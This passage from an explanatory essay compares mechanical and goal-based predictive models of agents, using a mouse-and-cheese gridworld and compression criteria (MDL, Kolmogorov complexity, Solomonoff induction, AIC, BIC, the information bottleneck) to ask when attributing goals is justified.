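# Compact predictive models of agents and the attribution of goals

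## What are a predictive model of an agent and a goal attribution?

A predictive model of an agent is a description that lets an observer predict, with certainty or some probability, what the agent will do next. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm, a thermostat or a chess program, and it need not have a mind. The model may mention a goal, as in "the mouse is trying to get to the cheese", or leave goals out, as in "the mouse turns left whenever it meets a wall". A model is compact if it takes little space to write down. A goal attribution is the claim that an agent has a particular goal, which is a stronger claim than that a model mentioning the goal predicts the agent's behavior well. How predictive models relate to goal attributions is a problem in the philosophy of mind, and it also arises in computer science when researchers try to infer what people want from what they do.

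### The parts of a model

In one example, a mouse and a piece of cheese are in different cells of a ten-by-ten grid. At each step, the mouse moves one cell up, down, left or right. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a smaller version, in which the cheese is either to the left or to the right of the mouse.

The mouse's policy is the rule that gives its action in each situation. If the cheese stays where it is and the mouse always makes the same move from a given cell, the policy is a table with 99 rows, one for each cell without cheese, and each row gives one of the four moves. A policy can also contain probabilities, such as a nine in ten chance that the mouse goes up from a certain cell. The table includes cells that the mouse never enters. An observer who watches the mouse run directly from one corner to cheese in the opposite corner sees 18 moves,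 which reveal 18 rows, and needs a model to predict the other 81.

A mechanical model maps inputs directly to outputs without using the idea of a goal. The full table is a mechanical model, and so is a short rule such as "go up until you hit a wall, then turn right". Orseau, McGill and Legg call such a model a device in *Agents and Devices* (2018). In their gridworld, a device's next move depends only on its last move and the contents of the cell ahead (a wall, nothing, or a balloon in one of four colours). That makes 24 contexts and more than a hundred trillion deterministic devices, including one that follows the walls.

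A goal-based model predicts the mouse's moves indirectly. It starts with a utility function, which gives each outcome a score, such as 1 for the cheese cell and 0 for every other cell. In the model, the mouse acts to raise this score. (A function that scores single steps is usually called a reward function.) A utility function alone predicts nothing, because it doesn't specify how the mouse goes about raising the score. The model also needs a planner, a rule that turns the utility function into a policy. A fully rational planner picks, in every cell, a move on a shortest path to the cheese.

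Planners need not be rational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines the planner as including all of an agent's rationality and all its biases. Orseau and colleagues use a planner that errs at random, taking one of the best moves most of the time and some other move with a small probability ε. MacDermott and colleagues use one that favours a move more strongly the higher its expected utility, with a single number to set how strongly. Real creatures also err systematically. For example, a mouse with a short-sighted planner might ignore cheese more than three steps away and wander about until it came close.

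Sometimes the model also needs beliefs. Suppose someone moves the cheese while the mouse is looking elsewhere, and the mouse runs to the old cell. A model in which the mouse seeks the cheese and knows its location predicts this wrongly. Giving the modeled mouse the belief that the cheese has not moved corrects the prediction without changing the utility function or the planner.

### Why prediction and compression are the same task

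An observer might need to report the mouse's moves to a friend in as few binary digits, or bits, as possible. If the observer has no idea where the mouse will go, they can use the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11 for the four possible moves. This corresponds to a model that gives each move a probability of 1/4, and each code's length is −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits.

In general, an event to which a model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so halving the probability adds one bit. There are few short codes (two of one binary digit and four of two), so they are best kept for the events the model expects. Grünwald says in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that this is the only reasonable way to encode data with a model that assigns probabilities.

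Now suppose the observer and the friend share a goal-based model that gives the move towards the cheese a probability of 0.9. When the mouse makes that move, encoding it takes −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15, bits.

A message can't contain 0.15 of a digit, but a long run of moves can average 0.15 digits per move with a technique called arithmetic coding, which *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains step by step. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and cuts it into one piece for each possible move, with widths proportional to the model's probabilities for those moves. The sender keeps the piece for the move the mouse made, cuts that piece in the same way for the next move, and so on for every move, then transmits one binary number that lies inside the final interval. The friend, who has the same model, repeats the cuts and reads off the moves.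 The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the moves the mouse made. For a hundred moves at 0.9 each, the width is about 0.000027, so about 15 bits are enough to identify the interval, plus a bit or two of overhead for the whole message. Without the model, the same moves take 200 bits.

Unexpected moves take many bits to encode. If the model spreads its remaining 0.1 evenly over the other three moves, each has a probability of 1/30 and takes 4.9 bits. Encoding 100 moves by a mouse that makes the expected move 90 times then takes about 63 bits. A more confident model, which gives the expected move a probability of 0.99, needs about 84 bits for the same mouse, because each of the ten unexpected moves now takes over 8. A model that is certain of the expected move cannot encode an unexpected one, which is one reason useful goal-based models contain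 a planner that can make mistakes.

The goal also doesn't always determine the mouse's next move. When the cheese is both above the mouse and to its right, two moves are equally good, and a model that assigns each a probability of 0.45 has a log loss of about 1.15 bits whichever one the mouse makes.

Message length therefore measures how well a model predicts, and the model whose probabilities fit best gives the shortest message. For text, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the compressed length of a passage as the sum of −log₂ p over its successive words or word-pieces, where p is the probability that a language model gave to each. Delétang and colleagues point out that standard language-model training already minimises this quantity.

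Conversely, any compression program can be used as a predictor. If adding "up" to the record of the mouse's moves lengthens the compressed file by three bits, the program has in effect given "up" a probability of 2⁻³, or 1/8. Delétang and colleagues used this method to generate new data with gzip, an ordinary file compression program.

All this assumes that the friend already has the model. If not, the observer must send that too. The mechanical table takes two bits for each of its 99 rows, or 198 bits. Naming the cheese cell takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, plus the bits needed to write down the planner. The same planner works for any cheese cell, whereas a table that covers every possible cheese cell needs 9,900 rows. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly remark that a reward function is usually a much more succinct description of a task than the policy, especially when the task requires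 planning.

### The physical, design and intentional stances

Philosophy has a version of the distinction between these kinds of model that doesn't involve counting bits. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how one might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer and described three strategies, which he called stances.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts an object's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. Predicting the chess computer's move this way would mean tracing the electricity through every circuit. Dennett thought this was possible in principle but pointless. People take this stance mostly when an object is simple or has broken.

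The design stance ignores what an object is made of and assumes that it works as its designer intended. For example, anyone who knows a computer's program can predict its response by following the instructions. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the simpler example of an alarm clock, which will ring at the time it is set for whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock malfunctions. If the clock were pumped full of liquid helium, he notes, we could predict its behavior only from physics.

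By 1971 the best chess programs were too complicated for even their own designers to predict in this way. An opponent could still work out the best move, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expect the program to make it. Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance. In the 1981 version, the predictor decides to treat the object as a rational agent and works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world, and then which desires it ought to have. The predictor then expects the object to act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. For example, if a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, someone who has never studied mazes can predict that it will go to the cheese.

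The intentional stance produces goal-based models, in which desires supply the utility function and the assumption of rationality supplies the planner. The physical stance produces mechanical models. The design stance is harder to classify, because Dennett says that its notion of function is relative to a purpose. But a design-stance description of an alarm clock, such as "rings at the hour on the dial", maps an input to an output without supposing that the clock wants anything, so it counts as a mechanical model. Orseau and colleagues compare only the intentional and physical stances, using three objects from Dennett.

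Newton's laws directly give the parabola that a falling stone follows, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it takes that path and not another. For a thermostat, a mechanical description ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") and a goal ("keep the temperature close to the setting") are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, can play well without searching through future moves, by reacting only to the current position. A mechanical description of this network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

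The Go example is weaker than it looks, because "it wants to win" predicts a move only for someone who can work out which moves win. A good part of the model's length is therefore in the planner, which a predictor who plays badly doesn't have. Dennett recognized this problem in chess, where his predictions could fail simply because he was not as good as the computer at finding the best move.

Even a strong chess player can rarely predict the exact move. On Dennett's account, the intentional stance narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones. Even this imprecise prediction shortens the message needed to report the move. If 30 equally likely moves are narrowed to six equally likely ones, the message shrinks from 4.9 bits to 2.6.

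### Three claims about a goal

Suppose the goal-based model does well on the mouse. We could then make three claims. The weakest is that the model predicts well. A stronger claim is that it is the most efficient model available, meaning that no rival does as well when we count both a model's errors and what it takes to state and use it. The third is the goal attribution, that the mouse has the goal of getting the cheese.

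A goal attribution can predict accurately without being efficient. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room, which one could treat as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that, and Dennett chose the belief and desire to fit. "It stays where it is" makes the same prediction in fewer words.

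It is also not obvious that a system has a goal just because a model that attributes one to it is efficient. An electrician once explained to Dennett how to protect a water pump by saying that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground and can be tricked with a more obvious path. This may be the handiest model for an electrician in a hurry, but few people would conclude that lightning wants anything. The inference can also fail in the opposite direction. A beginner at chess wants to win, but a model that pairs this goal with a rational planner will predict the beginner's moves badly because it misrepresents how the beginner plans.

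Dennett's own position moved between the two papers. In 1971 he kept prediction and possession apart. His definition, he wrote, does not say that such systems "really have beliefs and desires", only that ascribing them helps to explain and predict what the systems do, and the calculation is the same whatever one calls the things ascribed. By 1981 he was arguing that reliable predictability from the intentional stance is "all there is to being a true believer", and that what a system believes is whatever the most predictive interpretation assigns to it. This runs the three claims together, but deliberately, as a thesis about what belief is. (He later made compression the test of whether a pattern in the world is real.)

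McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, study when one can treat a system as if it were an agent, and leave open whether a "true" agent must meet further conditions. They regard the mechanical description and the description in terms of goals and beliefs as compatible explanations of the same behaviour. Orseau and colleagues instead treat them as competing explanations, and compute from a system's behaviour the probability that it is an agent. MacDermott and colleagues read Dennett as saying that an observer may ascribe a goal when doing so is useful for prediction, and they try to measure how useful it is.

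McGregor and colleagues show that, in their framework, every system, even a lectern, can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs, though the interpretation may be trivial. If a goal-based description always exists, finding one that fits can hardly show that a system has a goal. Any support from prediction must therefore come from how well and how compactly the goal-based description predicts the system's behavior compared with the alternatives. Whether that is ever enough is the central question about compact models of agents.

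## Why can a simpler model of an agent predict better?

A detailed model of an agent can predict less accurately than a compact one because it reproduces chance details of the observed behavior along with the regular patterns. Often, though, the compact model is less accurate because it leaves things out.

Suppose the mouse has one habitual move in each cell. It makes that move nine times in ten and otherwise slips, going in one of the other three directions at random. An observer watches the mouse pass through every cell once and copies each move into a table. The table matches the record perfectly, but about ten of its rows contain slips. On the mouse's next tour, the table correctly predicts about 81% of the moves, whereas a table of the mouse's actual habits would predict 90%. Statisticians call this overfitting. The model fits the old data so closely that it predicts new data less well.

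Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, demonstrate overfitting with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomial curves to random samples of 30 observations. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, and each further degree allows the curve one more bend. Curves of higher degree fitted the samples more closely, but the error on new observations fell only up to degree 4 and then rose. Fit to the sample could not have identified degree 4 as the best predictor because, as Grünwald points out, a polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass exactly through any n points.

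### Bias, variance and noise

The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

To see where these come from, suppose that each observation is y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true pattern and ε is a random disturbance with mean zero and variance σ². A method that estimates f from a sample makes the prediction f̂(x), and would have made a somewhat different one from another sample. Averaging over all samples of the same size gives

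E[(y − f̂(x))²] = (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + E[(f̂(x) − E[f̂(x)])²] + σ²

The first term is the squared bias, which measures how far the average prediction lies from the truth. It is large when a model is too rigid to represent the pattern. The second is the variance, which measures how much the prediction changes from sample to sample. It is large when a model has many parameters to estimate from little data. The noise σ² remains even if we know f exactly. Gigerenzer and Brighton refer readers to *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, by Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, for the fullest treatment.

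For example, in the cell just below the cheese, the mouse goes up with probability 0.9. We predict its next move from that cell with a number between 0 and 1, where the outcome counts as 1 if the mouse goes up and 0 if it doesn't. A rigid model always predicts 0.8. Its squared bias is 0.01, its variance is zero because it doesn't use the data, and the noise is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so its expected squared error is 0.10. A flexible model predicts the frequency with which the mouse has gone up so far. It has no bias, but its variance after n visits is 0.09/n, so its expected squared error is 0.09 + 0.09/n. This is 0.18 after one visit and falls to 0.10, the same as the rigid model's, after nine. With fewer than nine visits, the rigid model predicts better on average despite its bias.

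A false model can even predict better than one that can represent the true pattern. Gigerenzer and Brighton invented a place whose temperatures follow a polynomial of degree 3 and drew samples of 30 noisy observations from it. Polynomials of degree 2 fitted to these samples predicted better than polynomials of degree 10, even though only the latter can represent the true pattern exactly.

The goal-based model of the mouse is mainly prone to bias. If the mouse always walks around a damp patch that the model leaves out, more observations won't correct the model's predictions there. The table can represent the detour, but it is mainly prone to variance because it has a hundred rows to estimate separately.

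### Simple rules against regression

Decision researchers have found the same effect in real data. A typical task is to say which of two cities has more inhabitants, using cues such as whether each has a football team in the top league. Multiple regression estimates a weight for every cue and adds up the weighted cues. A rule called tallying uses no weights and just counts the cues in favor of each city. Another rule, take-the-best, ranks the cues by how often each one alone gives the right answer, then decides using only the highest-ranked cue on which the two cities differ.

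Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared these methods on 20 data sets, fitting each method to one part of the data and testing it on another, as Gigerenzer and Brighton report. Regression fitted the known data best, but on average both simple rules predicted the new data more accurately. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues per decision, while the other two methods looked up 7.7. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists said that take-the-best would do five to ten percentage points worse than regression, and nobody guessed that it would do better.

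Experienced retail managers often treat a customer as inactive after nine months without a purchase. Wübben and Wangenheim compared this mechanical rule, which contains a single number, with a statistical model of purchasing that uses more information and much more computation. The nine-month rule was better at identifying inactive customers.

Gigerenzer and Brighton attribute the success of take-the-best to its low variance. Real cues overlap (a city with a top football team is more likely to have a large airport), and most methods try to estimate the overlap, which takes a lot of data. Take-the-best ignores it. When they changed the rule's ranking of cues to account for overlap, its accuracy dropped to about that of the more elaborate methods. They also compared the two versions in two artificial environments where they knew the true pattern. The version that ignores overlap predicted better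 in one and worse in the other, and in both cases the difference was almost entirely in the variance.

### The reply from regularized models

In these contests, nothing held the regression's weights in check. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, argue that this is why it lost. Their starting point is ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimize

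‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

Here X contains the cues and y the outcomes, so the first term measures the error on the known data. The second term penalizes large weights. With θ = 0 this is ordinary regression. Raising θ pulls the weights towards zero, which adds some bias but makes them less sensitive to the particular sample. Adding such a penalty is called regularization, and here it amounts to a prior belief that the weights are probably small.

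Parpart and colleagues then studied a version in which the observer knows from the start whether each cue counts for or against an option. They proved that as the prior becomes infinitely strong, the weights become equal relative to one another, and the model becomes tallying. A second model, whose prior suppresses the overlap between cues, becomes take-the-best in the same limit. The simple rules and ordinary regression are thus opposite ends of a scale. Across the same 20 data sets, a model between the two ends always predicted best. The amount of data also mattered. For house prices, take-the-best beat ordinary regression with 20 training cases but lost to it with 100.

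This is a good answer to the claim that throwing information away is itself an advantage. It helps less when someone has 20 observations, because the best value of θ depends on the environment and they still have to choose it. *Robust priors for regularized regression* describes a compromise that pulls the weights towards those of a simple rule instead of towards zero, while letting the data override the rule.

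Counting parameters is also a poor way to tell which models will overfit. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) warns against assuming that models with many parameters necessarily predict worse, or that the simplest model is always best in a new environment. Modern neural networks have enough parameters to memorize their training data, yet they often predict new data well. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that researchers still disagree about whether the usual argument for simplicity applies to these networks. They measure complexity in bits. They train a network on successive blocks of data, add up the bits needed to encode each block's labels using the network trained on the earlier blocks, and subtract the bits that the fully trained network needs. On two standard collections of labeled images, the correlation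 between this difference and the networks' generalization error was above 0.9.

### The two-part code

Bits are useful here because they put a model's complexity and its errors on one scale. In a two-part code, the sender transmits a model H and then the data D, encoded with the help of that model. The total length is

L(H) + L(D|H), where L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H)

Choosing the model with the smallest total is the simplest form of the minimum description length (MDL) principle. An extra row in a table or an extra parameter in a curve is worth including only if stating it takes fewer bits than it saves on the data.

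We can now compare ways of reporting the mouse's moves to a friend. Guessing needs no model and takes 2 bits per step. Sending a table takes 2 bits per row, or 200 bits if, for round numbers, it has a row for each of 100 cells. If the table is right 90% of the time and divides the remaining probability evenly among the other three moves, each step again takes about 0.63 bits on average.

The goal-based model needs 6.6 bits to name the cheese cell and, let us say, 60 bits for the planner. Suppose it is right 80% of the time, because the mouse has some odd habits that the model leaves out. Each of the other three moves then has a probability of 1/15, and a step costs on average

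0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂ 15 ≈ 1.04 bits

Both models also need a few bits to state how often they are right, which we can ignore because the number is about the same for each. The totals, in bits, are:

| Steps observed | Guessing | Goal-based model | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 119 | 231 |
| 100 | 200 | 171 | 263 |
| 324 | 648 | 403 | 403 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,106 | 827 |

For the first 69 steps, guessing gives the shortest message, because there is too little behavior for any model to save more length than its own description adds. The goal-based model then gives the shortest message up to about 324 steps, and the table gives the shortest after that.

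The table takes so long to catch up because it needs a separate row for each cell. Each row takes 2 bits and saves about 1.37 bits, compared with guessing, every time the mouse visits that cell, so there is no net saving until the second visit. To beat the goal-based model as well, the table needs an average of a little over three visits per cell.

This also shows how the two-part code guards against overfitting. The table copied from a single tour matches all 100 moves, so once the friend has the table, sending the moves takes almost no additional bits. But the table takes 200 bits, the same as sending the moves with no model, because the observer has only copied the record into another format without finding any regularity in it.

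The mouse doesn't change at step 324. It has the same habits at step 200, when the goal-based model is shorter, as at step 400, when the table is shorter. So we can't tell whether the mouse has a goal just because a goal-based model gives the shortest description of a particular record. Grünwald makes a similar point about simplicity in general. He defends preferring simple models as a good strategy when data are scarce, and rejects the idea that this preference rests on simple models being more likely to be true. The model that MDL selects may become more complex as data accumulate.

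### Moving the cheese

Suppose someone moves the cheese, and the mouse runs to the new cell. The old table is now useless, and a new one takes another 200 bits. The goal-based model keeps the same planner and needs only another 6.6 bits to specify the new cell. If the friend can see the cheese, even those bits are unnecessary.

If the cheese spends 100 of the 1,000 steps in each of ten different cells, the ten tables take 2,000 bits, and encoding the moves brings the total to about 2,627. Guessing still takes only 2,000. The goal-based model takes 60 bits for the planner, 66 for the ten cells and 1,039 for the moves, or about 1,165 in all. When the cheese stayed in one place for all 1,000 steps, the table took 278 fewer bits than the goal-based model.

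With ten positions, the tables do become shorter overall once the mouse has taken about 455 steps at each one. But each new position needs its own table, which the observer can fill in only after watching the mouse there. The goal-based model makes a prediction for a new position before the mouse has taken any steps there.

That prediction depends on the mouse still seeking the cheese. If the mouse had been running to a warm corner where the cheese happened to be, it would keep running there after the cheese was moved, and the goal-based model would be wrong from the first step. The calculation above assumes that the model stays right 80% of the time wherever the cheese is, and we can test this only by moving the cheese and watching the mouse.

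### How much does a planner cost?

The result also depends on the assumption that the planner can be described in 60 bits. That is the length of seven or eight characters of ordinary text, too short for a working route-finding program in a general-purpose programming language. The figure is reasonable only if the sender and the friend already share a language in which "take a shortest path to" is a short phrase.

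If they both have the planner already, it adds no bits, and with the cheese in one place the goal-based model is the shortest from step 7 to about step 470. If the planner adds more than about 133 bits, the goal-based model is never the shortest, because by the time it is shorter than guessing, the table is shorter still. The planner's length matters less when the situation varies. With ten cheese positions and 100 steps at each, the goal-based model would still be the shortest with a planner of nearly 900 bits.

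Information theory has no agreed way to set the length of a model's description. Grünwald points out that the same model can have a very long description under one code and quite a short one under another. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) likewise notes the "considerable degree of freedom" in specifying a two-part code. But the sender must fix the code before seeing the data, because afterwards they could always invent one that encodes the mouse's exact route as "1".

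With enough data, the choice of code often stops mattering. Grünwald explains that, for many families of models, MDL will eventually select the true model under any code fixed in advance, provided that the true model is among the candidates. But MDL favors the goal-based model of the mouse when records are short, and the choice of code can then decide the result. Other criteria, such as AIC, BIC and those based on Kolmogorov complexity, penalize complexity in different ways.

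## Which compression criteria have been proposed for choosing between models?

The two-part code does not specify how many bits it takes to describe each model. Several criteria set this number by a general rule, based on the length of a computer program, the flexibility of the model, or the number of parameters fitted to the data.

### Programs as descriptions

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x of binary digits is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and stops:

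K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

U is a universal computer, which can run any program, and |p| is the length of the program p in bits. Any regularity that a program can exploit lowers K(x), whether a repeated route, a wall-following rule or a planner with a cheese cell.

Most long strings have no short program, because they far outnumber the short programs. If the mouse chose 100 moves at random, the chance that some program of 190 bits or fewer would output the 200-bit record is less than one in 1,000. An observer who finds a 100-bit program for the record has therefore almost certainly found a real regularity, provided they chose the programming language before seeing the data.

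The choice of language matters little for a very long record but can matter for a shorter one. According to the invariance theorem, the Kolmogorov complexities of x on two universal computers differ by at most a constant, which depends on the computers but not on x. A program written for the first computer can run on the second if we put an interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter has the same length for every program. An interpreter can easily take thousands of bits, while the two models of the mouse differed by less than 300 bits after 1,000 steps with the cheese in one place.

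Kolmogorov complexity is also impossible to compute in general. An observer who finds a program that outputs x knows that K(x) is no larger than that program's length, but usually can't rule out a shorter one. Gregory Chaitin proved that any formal system of mathematics has a limit L, and no proof in the system can show that a particular string has complexity above L. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that L is at most a few thousand bits on typical machines.

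K(x) also combines pattern and noise into a single total. For 10,000 moves by a mouse that slips one time in ten, the shortest program would use about 6,300 bits to encode the slips and 200 bits for a table of the mouse's habits.

### Averaging over all programs

Ray Solomonoff's proposal was to average the predictions of every program, with more weight on the shorter ones. Orseau and colleagues use a version for systems with inputs:

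M(y|x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ_d) d(y|x)

Here x is the sequence of situations, y is the sequence of moves, and the sum runs over every program d that gives probabilities for the moves. The length of d in bits is ℓ_d. All the terms are positive, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms gives, for every program d,

log₂ 1/M(y|x) ≤ log₂ 1/d(y|x) + ℓ_d

So a message encoded with the mixture is longer than one encoded with the best program by at most the length of that program, however long the record is. If a 260-bit program describes the mouse's habits exactly, the mixture needs at most 0.26 extra bits per move over 1,000 moves, and at most 0.00026 over a million. If the program predicts every move with certainty, the mixture can give the mouse's actual move a probability below one half at most 260 times.

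The bound doesn't restrict when these losses happen, so they could all come just after someone moves the cheese. The mixture also can't be computed, because it includes programs that run forever without giving an answer, and no general method can identify them all.

Using program length to tell agents from devices has another difficulty. The set of all programs includes programs that contain a planner, so, as Orseau and colleagues point out, an agent's description as a device can be longer than its description as an agent by at most the length of an interpreter for agents.

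The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, also penalizes running time. In a simple version, a program of length ℓ that runs for t steps has weight 2^(−ℓ)/t, so its cost in bits is

ℓ + log₂ t

Under the speed prior, doubling a program's running time adds one bit to its penalty. If a planner examines 1,000 routes before each move while the table needs a single look-up, the planner's penalty is about 10 bits larger. This is much less than the 133 bits saved by describing the planner and cheese cell instead of the table. The speed prior is computable, but the guarantee is weaker if the true program is slow, because slow programs get low weight.

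A criterion that penalizes running time has to do so for both agents and devices. Orseau and colleagues' framework finds an agent's best actions with the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of an action from the values of the situations that can follow it, and does not penalize the agent for this computation. If the framework penalized only devices for computation, almost everything could look like an agent. The paper suggests compensating by, for example, giving a utility function of length ℓ the weight 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ).

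### Models with adjustable parameters

Many practical models contain parameters to be estimated, such as the probability θ that the mouse makes the expected move. The Bayesian marginal likelihood averages the probability of the data D over all values of θ:

P(D|M) = ∫ P(D|θ, M) w(θ) dθ

The prior w gives the plausibility of each parameter value before the observations. The code length is −log₂ P(D|M), which equals the total length when we encode the moves one at a time, predicting each from the moves before it. The marginal likelihood P(D|M) therefore measures how well the model would have predicted the moves as they came in.

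Orseau and colleagues treat their planner's error rate this way. Let θ be the probability that a move is the expected one. With a uniform prior on θ, the probability of a particular sequence of T moves, k of them expected, is 1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, k)), where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k moves out of T. For 320 expected moves out of 400, the code length is 293.1 bits. It would be 288.8 bits if the best value of θ, 0.8, were known in advance, so not knowing θ adds 4.3 bits.

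No separate penalty for complexity is needed, because a flexible model spreads its prior over many parameter values that fit badly. But the result is therefore sensitive to the prior. Making the uniform prior on an unbounded parameter ten times as wide lengthens the code by about 3.3 bits, even though it hardly changes the model's predictions after a long record.

Refined MDL tries to do without a prior. Jorma Rissanen, who introduced the MDL principle, developed it using a code called normalized maximum likelihood:

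L(D) = −log₂ P(D|θ̂(D)) + log₂ Σ P(D′|θ̂(D′))

θ̂(D) is the parameter value that fits D best. The sum runs over every record D′ that could have occurred, and adds up the probability of each under the parameter value that fits it best. Its logarithm is called the parametric complexity. A model that could have fitted almost any record has a high parametric complexity, so a good fit to the actual record is less impressive.

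For example, a tour through 100 cells has 4¹⁰⁰ possible records, and for each record, the family of all tables without slips contains a table that gives it probability 1. These probabilities sum to 4¹⁰⁰, so the family's parametric complexity is 200 bits. This equals the length of a table written out as 100 rows at 2 bits each, but calculating it doesn't require choosing a code for the tables. A model that always guesses has no parameters, so its parametric complexity is zero.

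This code is longer than the best fit in hindsight by the same number of bits for every record, and no other code has a smaller worst-case excess. However, the sum is infinite for some common families, including normal distributions whose mean can be any number. The observer must then restrict the range of the mean, which is another choice made before seeing the data. The sum can also be very hard to calculate for complicated models.

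### AIC and BIC

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are much easier to calculate. They need only the best fit, the number k of parameters and, for BIC, the number n of observations. In bits:

AIC = −log₂ P(D|θ̂) + 1.44k

BIC = −log₂ P(D|θ̂) + (k/2) log₂ n

(Statisticians usually use natural logarithms and double everything, which gives penalties of 2k and k ln n.)

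Hirotugu Akaike's information criterion (AIC) estimates how well a fitted model would predict a new record of the same size from the same source. A fitted parameter picks up some of the noise in the data, so on average it fits that data 0.72 bits better than the parameter's true value would. On a new record with different noise, it does 0.72 bits worse than the true value on average. The original fit therefore overstates how well the model will predict by about 1.44 bits per parameter, and AIC subtracts this amount.

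In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*, Forster and Sober (1994) argued that Akaike's result solves an old problem in the philosophy of science by explaining why simplicity aids prediction without assuming that nature is simple. Extra parameters carry an expected penalty in accuracy whatever the world is like, and are worth including only if they improve fit by more than that penalty. The same reasoning favors a unified theory, which uses one parameter where separate theories would each have to estimate their own.

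I think this explains overfitting well, but it doesn't account for simplicity in general. Akaike's theorem is an approximation for large samples and model families that satisfy certain mathematical conditions. It concerns new data from the same source, so it doesn't guarantee that a model will still work after someone moves the cheese. It also applies to parameters that vary continuously. Naming one of 100 cells as the mouse's goal takes 6.6 bits in the two-part code but adds nothing to k, so an observer could try all 100 cells and keep the best fit without any penalty for the search.

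More data also does not eliminate AIC's errors. Even in long records, AIC includes a useless extra parameter about 16% of the time.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz derived in 1978, approximates the marginal likelihood for large samples. Its penalty per parameter increases by one bit each time the number of observations quadruples. If the true model is among the candidates, the probability that BIC selects it approaches 1 as the number of observations grows. With few observations, though, the penalty can exclude a parameter that has a small but real effect.

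Forster and Sober objected to treating such scores as evidence that a simpler family is more probable. Every straight line is a parabola with no bend, so the family of straight lines can't be more probable than the family of parabolas. Bayesians can reply by comparing straight lines with parabolas that bend, but then they need a reason to give the straight lines a substantial prior probability.

### A case where the criteria disagree

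Suppose the mouse makes the expected move 168 times out of 200 in the light and 152 times out of 200 in the dark. One model uses a single rate of 80%, and another uses separate rates of 84% and 76%.

At their best fits, the models need 288.8 and 285.9 bits to encode which moves were expected, plus the same number of bits each to encode the directions of the slips. The second rate therefore saves 2.9 bits and is worth including if the penalty is smaller than that.

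| Criterion | Penalty for the second rate (bits) | Model selected |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1.44 | Two rates |
| Marginal likelihood, uniform priors | 3.36 | One rate |
| Refined MDL | 3.72 | One rate |
| BIC | 4.32 | One rate |

The criteria give different results because they serve different purposes. If the true rates are 84% and 76%, using a single rate will waste about 2.9 bits over the next 400 moves, while estimating a second rate adds only about 0.7 bits of expected error. If the rates are equal, estimating a second rate still adds about 0.7 bits and brings no benefit. Someone who only wants good predictions therefore has more to lose by leaving out the second rate than by including it.

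Someone who wants to know whether light affects the mouse should be more cautious, because even if light made no difference, chance would produce a saving this large in about one record in 22. With 400 observations, BIC would include a useless second rate only about 1.4% of the time.

### Keeping only what helps to predict

Another group of criteria measures how much of the past an observer needs to remember. They come from rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed to find how far one can compress a signal without exceeding a permitted average error D:

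R(D) = min I(X;T), subject to E[d(X,T)] ≤ D

X is the original signal, T is the compressed version, and d measures the error. The mutual information I(X;T) is the number of bits that T gives about X. The result depends on our choice of d. If d is the distance between the mouse's real and recorded positions, we may use many bits on positions that are irrelevant to where it goes next.

The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced, replaces this error with the loss of information about a second variable Y. The observer chooses T to minimize

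I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

If X is the past and Y is the future, the first term measures memory and the second measures prediction. The number β sets how many bits of memory a bit of prediction is worth.

For example, suppose a mouse always moves after a pause and pauses half the time after a move. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, analyze a process with this structure. The past gives about 0.25 bits of information about the future, but remembering whether the last step was a pause takes about 0.92 bits. If the only options are to remember it or forget it, remembering is worthwhile when β is above about 3.65. The method does not determine β, and it requires the joint probabilities of past and future, which are hard to estimate from a short record.

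If β increases without limit, the observer keeps everything that improves prediction and as little else as possible. In computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes, the result is a set of causal states. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

past ~ past′ if and only if P(future | past) = P(future | past′)

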